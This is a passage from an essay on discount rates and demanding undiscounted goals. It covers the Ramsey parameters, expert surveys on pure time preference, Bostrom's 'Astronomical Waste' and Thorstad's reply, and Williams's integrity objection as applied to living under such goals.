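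Raising δ and raising η have opposite effects if people grow poorer. Suppose consumption falls by 1 per cent a year for fifty years. With Nordhaus's values, an extra pound for the people alive at the end counts about 0.4 times as much as a pound today. With δ = 0.1 per cent and η = 4, it counts about seven times as much, because those people will need it more. Raising η therefore helps to stop the poor from making sacrifices for the rich, whichever generation is poorer, while raising δ favours the earlier generation even when it is the richer one.

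However, a high η also gives more weight to a poor person's losses than to a rich person's when both are alive at the same time. Dasgupta compares someone who consumes $360 a year with someone who consumes $36,000. At η = 1, a 1 per cent loss to the poor person is as bad as a 1 per cent loss to the rich person. At η = 2, it is as bad as a 50 per cent loss to the rich person, and at η = 3, a 93 per cent loss.

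With no time preference, η would have to be about 6.7 to bring the best saving rate down to 15 per cent. The rich person's equivalent loss would then be about 98 per cent, leaving roughly $600 a year. So at this value of η, Britain would not have to save more than it already did, but rich people would have to give nearly everything they have to the poor. The demand on the present would be at least as great, though it would fall on different people.

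The economist Thomas Schelling made the related point that rich countries express concern for future victims of climate change but give little aid to poor people today. Dasgupta replies that people who damage the climate are responsible for the harm, whereas much present poverty has causes, such as bad government, that foreigners cannot easily remove. The distinction is reasonable, but it goes beyond the formula, which depends on how much people consume and not on who made them poor.

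For an agent with some other goal, it may be impossible to correct η without changing the goal. If an agent wants gold and can always turn a unit of resources into a unit of gold, extra resources never lose their value to it, so its η is 0 and it should save everything until the last possible moment.

### What do experts recommend?

*Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed over 200 academics who had published on discounting. The most common recommended rate of pure time preference was zero, but the median was 0.5 per cent a year and the mean was 1.1 per cent. The results therefore did not confirm the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's claim of broad agreement on a rate at or near zero.

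The experts agreed more about the overall discount rate, which also allows for growth. Their median recommendation was 2 per cent, and more than three quarters found that rate acceptable, although recommendations ranged from 0 to 10 per cent. Most thought the rate should depend on both ethical judgements and market returns.

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, asked philosophers the same questions. They identified 46 with relevant publications, of whom 29 replied and only 15 gave any numbers. The philosophers' median δ was 0.075 per cent, much lower than the economists', and their median η was 1.25, against the economists' 1. The lower δ raises the weight on the future and the higher η reduces it, so in a climate model the two sets of values led to nearly identical policies, with warming of about 1.4°C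 by 2100.

| Source of the values | δ | η | Share to save in Dasgupta's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 97.5% |
| Median economist | 0.5% | 1 | 87.5% |
| Median philosopher | 0.075% | 1.25 | 78.5% |
| Three individual philosophers | 0 | 2 | 50% |

The parameter values experts typically choose are nearly as demanding as Stern's by Dasgupta's test. The experts probably did not mean to recommend saving 80 or 90 per cent of income, because they were choosing parameters for judging public projects, and many criticised the simple Ramsey formula in their comments. The surveys are better evidence that few experts want a high rate of pure time preference than that they accept everything a low rate implies.

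### Safety before speed

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) considers a far larger future than the economists do, and estimates how much well-being is lost for each moment that people delay settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Bostrom assumes about 10¹³ stars there. If each star supported 10 billion people, the population would be 10²³. If each person lived for a century, every second of delay would lose about 30 trillion potential lives. Bostrom's larger estimate, for minds running on computers powered by the stars, is about 10²⁹ lives a second.

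Bostrom concludes that people who want to maximise total well-being should give preventing disaster priority over speeding up progress, although these figures seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while human choices might speed up or slow down settlement by years or decades. A disaster that prevented settlement altogether would lose everything. He calculates that reducing the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

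If the future lasts a billion years and each settled year is equally good, a delay of ten million years loses a hundredth of the total value, which is about what a one-point reduction in risk saves. With a pure time preference of 1 per cent a year, a delay of one year loses about a hundredth of the future's present value, so the same reduction in risk would be worth waiting only about a year. Bostrom's priority for safety over speed therefore depends heavily on giving all times equal weight.

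Bostrom's argument extends to other undiscounted goals that could use the resources of many galaxies, such as making gold. It does not extend to a goal that concerns only people who already exist. He accepts that someone with such a goal should care more about speed, because many people alive today will die if life-extending technology arrives late.

If the argument succeeds, it demands much more than a high saving rate. Lowering the risk by one part in a billion would be worth a year of the settled supercluster, or about 10²¹ century-long lives, which is more than a hundred billion times the number of people alive today. Present needs would matter almost entirely for their effect on later safety.

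David Thorstad challenges the size of these stakes in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). He argues that each reduction in risk is worth less if the danger stays high. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to survive for about nine more centuries. Reducing the risk to 9 per cent for this century alone adds only about ten years, because some later disaster will probably end humanity anyway.

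Bostrom's figures hold only if the danger eventually becomes very small. It might, for example if people spread to so many planets that no single disaster could reach them all. Even a 1 per cent chance that humanity will be safe for a billion years after this century would make the one-point reduction worth about 100,000 years. Thorstad's objection shows that the stakes depend on forecasts about remote centuries, for which there is little evidence, but they remain large for someone who takes such chances at face value.

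### What would it be like to live this way?

Hollerith later described what he called his period of loyalty to goal system zero, when he valued his life and himself only for their usefulness to the goal.

He did not present this as a burden. He was attracted partly by the idea that someone with an open-ended view of what is worth doing cannot fail, but only succeed to a greater or lesser degree. He also stressed that the best thing for him to do was often to stop planning and relax with something immediately rewarding. He called looking after such needs "keeping the ape happy".

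This is one person's recollection, but it answers a crude version of the complaint that an undiscounted goal would leave no time for rest. A person who works until they collapse usually achieves less over a lifetime than one who takes holidays. But the amount of rest this justifies depends entirely on how rest affects later work. If a pill removed the need for rest without harming health, someone who valued rest only as a means would have no reason to take another day off.

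In 1973 Bernard Williams raised a deeper objection to this kind of life. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family, who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and probably do more harm. Utilitarians would tell him to accept. Williams thought this advice ignored George's integrity, because it treats the commitments he has built his life around as one more item in a calculation about everyone's welfare.

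The objection is stronger against the common-end rule than against the effectiveness rule. Goal system zero would require George to give up his commitments and care only about a secure process for implementing goals. The effectiveness rule lets him keep them. If his goal is never to make weapons himself, refusing the job achieves it, however many weapons the other chemist makes. But if his goal is for the world to have as few weapons as possible, the rule requires him to take the job, and he can't complain that someone else chose the goal for him.

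Scheffler replies to the demandingness objection by letting people multiply the weight of their own interests when deciding whether they must make a sacrifice. This can protect a person from having to give up a holiday to bring strangers a slightly greater benefit, but not against numbers as large as Bostrom's. Even if George may count his own life a million times as heavily as a stranger's, 30 trillion lives still outweigh it. To refuse demands of that size, he would also need a limit on how much he can be required to sacrifice.

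Another reply is that an undiscounted goal may include enjoyment in the present. Someone who wants an enjoyable life but puts off all enjoyment until old age has failed to get what they want in most of their years.

How much such a person should save depends on how long the goal lasts. Suppose a woman lives off capital that earns 4 per cent a year, does not discount, and has η = 2. If she cares equally about herself and an endless line of descendants, she should save half her income. If she cares only about her own next fifty years, and is sure to live that long, she should save about 21 per cent at first, less over time, and eventually spend her capital. She gives her own years equal weight in both cases, so most of the extra sacrifice comes from caring about people after her.

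Anyone whose goal already includes enjoyment can make this reply, but it may not protect much of their enjoyment now. If the woman could turn one good day this year into two equally good days next year, she should give up the first day. If her goal includes everyone's enjoyment as much as her own, her own enjoyment over the next fifty years is a tiny part of what she wants. To keep a large share for herself, she has to care more about her own life than about other people's, which she can do while still weighing all times equally. Hollerith could not have made this reply while he followed goal system zero, because his own enjoyment was not one of his ends.
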